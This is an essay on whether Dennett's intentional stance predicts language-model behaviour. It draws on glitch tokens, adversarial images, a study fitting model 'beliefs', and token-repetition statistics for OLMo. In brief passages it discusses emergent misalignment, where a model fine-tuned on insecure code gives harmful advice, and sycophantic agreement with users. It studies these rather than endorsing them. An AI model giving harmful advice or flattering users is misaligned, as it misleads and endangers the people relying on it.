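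A defender of the intentional stance could reply that under-training is itself a belief-level explanation. Dennett's rule for ascribing beliefs is that people normally know the relevant truths they have had a chance to learn, and that sheltered people tend to be ignorant. By that rule, GPT-3 doesn't know the word " SolidGoldMagikarp" because the word rarely or never appeared in its training data.

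The paraphrase leads to a wrong prediction, though, because not knowing a word doesn't normally prevent copying it. A person can copy an unfamiliar string letter by letter, and GPT-J could copy unfamiliar nonsense strings too. Explaining the failure here requires knowing that the model processes tokens instead of letters, which is a fact about its design.

Intentional descriptions are also easy to revise after they fail. Dennett observes that when a person does something unexpected, we first suppose that they didn't hear or that they wanted something else, and only later question their rationality. When asked to repeat a glitch token, GPT-3 sometimes answered "You are not authorized to access this information". Someone could explain this by saying the model was hiding something, but they could also explain an insult or an unrelated word by choosing a different motive.

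The psychologist B. F. Skinner thought all talk of beliefs had this fault. Dennett compares the complaint to Molière's joke about a doctor who explains a sleeping powder by its power to cause sleep. But he also shows that intentional predictions made in advance risk being wrong. For example, he would bet that more than 900 of 1,000 American mathematicians, asked for seven times five, will answer 35, though this doesn't explain how their brains work.

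*The Intentional Stance LLMs Edition*, a 2024 essay, argues that the intentional stance is the best available tool for explaining language models. A reader replied that we say both thermostats and people "want" things but expect very different behavior from them, because we fill in many small variables from experience. Users may learn to predict a language model in the same way, and if so, less of their success comes from treating it as a rational agent.

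### Anomalies are a biased sample

Selection bias is a serious objection to concluding that intentional description works badly. People notice an anomaly because they expected sensible behavior and didn't get it, so a collection of anomalies consists of cases where that expectation failed. The intentional stance is bound to score badly on those cases.

The full test of OLMo v1.7 shows how large the effect can be. By Land and Bartolo's lenient standard for passing, 191 of the 49,575 tokens in the vocabulary failed. The expectation that the model will repeat what it is asked to repeat has a success rate of zero if we count only those 191 tokens, but 99.6% if we count the whole vocabulary. The rate would probably be higher still in ordinary use, because people rarely type the tokens that fail.

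A fairer assessment would test the stance on ordinary cases, as Smolin and Wilder (2026) did in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would have the higher average outcome. They asked the model 16 questions about each case, calling for probabilities, decisions and bets. They then used some of the answers to infer a single number, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, and used that number to predict the other answers.

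They had to avoid the lectern problem, because one number can encode any behavior at all if each answer is free to depend on it in any way. They therefore required the chance of choosing an action to change steadily in one direction as the belief rises. For decisions with a stated threshold, the rule was

log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of the belief − log-odds of the threshold)

where log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), α is a general bias toward acting, and β measures how consistently the model follows its belief. Suppose α is 0, the belief is 60% and the instructions are to act above one third. The odds are 1.5 and 0.5, a ratio of 3. With β = 3, the odds of acting are 3³, or 27 to 1, which is a probability of 96%. With β = 0.5, the odds are √3 to 1 and the probability is only 63%.

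For the most capable models, predictions of the held-out answers ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions also remained accurate when the researchers fitted the rule on some kinds of instruction, or some areas, and tested it on others. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Allowing a second number, or a more flexible relation between belief and answer, did not detectably improve the predictions.

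This is good evidence that intentional prediction works on ordinary decisions, and it suggests another bias in the collection of anomalies. Much of the glitch-token evidence comes from GPT-2, GPT-J and GPT-3, which are weak by current standards, and belief-based prediction works worst on weak models. The result is weaker evidence about what a belief is, since any system that computes one score for a question and bases every answer on it would do well. Smolin and Wilder also didn't test whether the inferred belief still predicts answers when the prompt contains a glitch token.

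The bias does not affect every comparison. The intentional-stance prediction that "the model will do as I ask" is the same for every token, so it can't identify which ones will fail. The record therefore supports using the design or physical stance to locate failures, but not abandoning the intentional stance elsewhere.

### Failures that people can anticipate

Emergent misalignment is a partial counterexample to moving down from the intentional stance to the design or physical stance when a prediction fails. The failed expectation, that a model trained on insecure code would otherwise remain a helpful assistant, was itself intentional. Researchers replaced it with another intentional description, of the model as a malicious character, and some of the predictions they drew from it about training prompts succeeded. The counterexample is only partial because they proposed this description after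 seeing the surprising result.

Another counterexample is a set of experiments by Zhou and Firestone, described in Buckner (2020), *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. They showed people meaningless images that classifiers label with confidence, and asked them to guess which label a machine would choose. People did well above chance for most of the images, judging by what each image looked like, without access to gradients. This works only when the misleading pattern is visible, so it would not have helped with the panda. Guessing above chance from a list of options is also a much looser prediction than FGSM's.

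### Predicting what the output will be about

Lower-level explanations predict the content of outputs poorly. Under-training does not explain why the output was "distribute", and linearity does not explain why it was "gibbon". The intentional stance does not predict exact outputs either. Dennett admits that it can't predict the words of a politician's speech, though it may predict that the politician will side with the unions. Similarly, the persona account predicts that a fine-tuned model will give harmful advice on unrelated subjects, but not which advice or on which questions. An embedding norm or a token count can't predict this general tendency.

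With a network's weights, one can also predict its exact output by running it. Dennett imagined Martians who predict the stock market from the motions of particles, which no person could do. The equivalent for a language model takes a moment on the right computer. This removes one of his main reasons for moving to a higher-level stance, that calculating at the lower level is impractical.

But running a model shows its output for only one prompt at a time. Testing every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 is feasible, but that vocabulary has 2.5 billion ordered pairs of tokens. Dennett argues that the Martians would also miss patterns that hold across many different particle motions. A list of outputs likewise shows that " TheNitrome" and " practition" fail, but not that both are leftovers of longer tokens. Someone would need to know that to look for more such leftovers in another vocabulary.

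### Does a trained network have a design?

*The Intentional Stance LLMs Edition* argues that developers train a language model to find the solution to a task rather than writing the solution into it, so working with the model is more like raising a child than using a tool. If so, the design stance gives little basis for predicting the model's behavior. The argument applies to what training produced, but not to the tokenizer, activation functions and weight decay, which developers chose deliberately. The successful explanations of glitch tokens relied on such choices.

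The weights themselves have a design only in a looser sense. Dennett argued that although nobody designed living things, natural selection makes it reasonable to expect them to respond well to common events in their surroundings. Training similarly makes it reasonable to expect a model to perform well on inputs like those it was trained on. It gives no such reason for a token that never appeared in training, because no training step rewarded the model for handling it. By Dennett's standard, the assumption of good design does not hold for that token, even if it holds for the rest of the vocabulary.

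Adversarial images raise a further problem because training may have worked well. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a network that relies on faint textures is doing what training rewarded, and only its users think it has failed. Buckner connects this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which "grue" means green before some future date and blue after it. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so we can't decide from the evidence alone which description to apply to future emeralds. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has shaped people to notice the similarities that were useful to their ancestors. A network has no such history and may generalize from patterns that people would never pick.

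This weakens one reason for abandoning the intentional stance here, which is that the network seems irrational when it calls the panda a gibbon. It may be generalizing sensibly from categories that differ from ours. But to predict its behavior this way, we first have to identify those categories, and so far the gradient has been a better guide to them than any account of the network's beliefs.

Buckner then asks whether the useful patterns that people can't see are real features of the world or artifacts of deep learning. An artifact in this sense is a regular by-product of an instrument, such as lens flare in a photograph. Another of his examples is the Gibbs phenomenon, in which a sum of smooth waves used to approximate a sharp step overshoots it by about 9% of its height. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but doesn't remove it. The overshoot correctly shows where the step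 is but gives the wrong height there. So a pattern can be useful for prediction, as Ilyas and colleagues showed theirs were, and still be an artifact.

Buckner concludes that the field needs a theory of such artifacts. They fit awkwardly into Dennett's scheme because a lens flare, for example, is neither something the lens is for nor a sign that it has broken. Predicting an artifact requires knowing what a process produces besides its intended result. Researchers have a small theory of this kind for glitch tokens, and anyone with access to the vocabulary can use it to list the likely leftovers of BPE. The explanations of adversarial images don't yet let an engineer list the fragile patterns that a given architecture will learn.

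### Is successful prediction enough for belief?

Recent philosophy of language models has revived interpretationism. According to Lederman and Mahowald (2024), this view holds that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if that hypothesis explains its behavior well. A 2025 definition by Goldstein and Lederman, which Smolin and Wilder quote, requires the hypothesis to predict the system's actions sufficiently well. A story invented after GPT-3's strange replies might count in favor of beliefs under the first definition, but under the second it would count only if it also predicted new replies.

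Critics doubt that predictive success shows anything about minds. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that even if a model's words can refer to things because the model maps its internal states onto the world, it doesn't follow that the model has mental properties. The paper also finds no strong evidence for the kind of agency people ascribe to models. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) finds the intentional stance harmless for thermostats but confusing for language models, whose outputs are sophisticated enough that people can keep taking the stance after it has stopped being useful. Neither criticism rules out using the stance to forecast behavior, which is all that Dennett's 1971 definition requires, but the second is a good reason to look for signs of where the stance will fail.

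Other philosophers want evidence from inside the system. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) examines internal representations as well as dispositions to act. Chalmers revisits two projects from the 1970s for interpreting a person from scratch. Donald Davidson's interpreter could use only behavior, whereas David Lewis's could use every physical fact about the person. Glitch tokens support Lewis's version. An interpreter who sees only the reply "You are not authorized to access this information" can't tell concealment from a faulty input, but would have a reason to suspect a fault after seeing that the token's embedding has shrunk almost to zero.

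It is also unclear what holds the beliefs when the intentional stance is applied to a language model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) considers the stance often helpful, but warns that context easily changes a model's apparent beliefs and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. *Tools Agents and Sycophantic Things* proposes treating each conversation as a separate subject. This suits everyday use but doesn't account for emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning changes behavior in many unconnected conversations. Applying the intentional stance to that result requires attributing the character to the fine-tuned model, or to a persona that recurs across its conversations.

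### Using the stances together

*Tools Agents and Sycophantic Things* recommends switching between the design and intentional stances or mixing them, and gives sycophancy as an example. From the intentional stance, a model agrees with users because it has inferred what they would like to hear. From the design stance, it agrees because training rewarded user satisfaction. Both explanations are plausible, but the essay applies them to behavior that was already familiar and doesn't use either to predict a new case.

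Glitch tokens are a better example because each stance contributes something the others lack. From the intentional stance, one would predict by default that the model will repeat any string a user asks it to. The design stance adds a reason this prediction could fail, which is that some tokens are under-trained. The physical stance adds a way to find likely failures by measuring each token's embedding in a particular model, since the prediction is likely to fail for tokens with short embeddings.

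The OLMo results show how to use such a warning.

| Forecast | Failures anticipated | False alarms | Tokens forecast correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token will repeat | 0 of 191 | 0 | 99.6% |
| The most suspect 2% will fail and the rest will repeat | 175 of 191 | 818 | 98.3% |

Combining the stances crudely makes the forecast worse overall, because about 82% of flagged tokens still work. The norm is more useful for adjusting confidence in the default forecast that the model will repeat the token. That forecast should change to failure only at the very lowest scores, where Land and Bartolo found no false positives.
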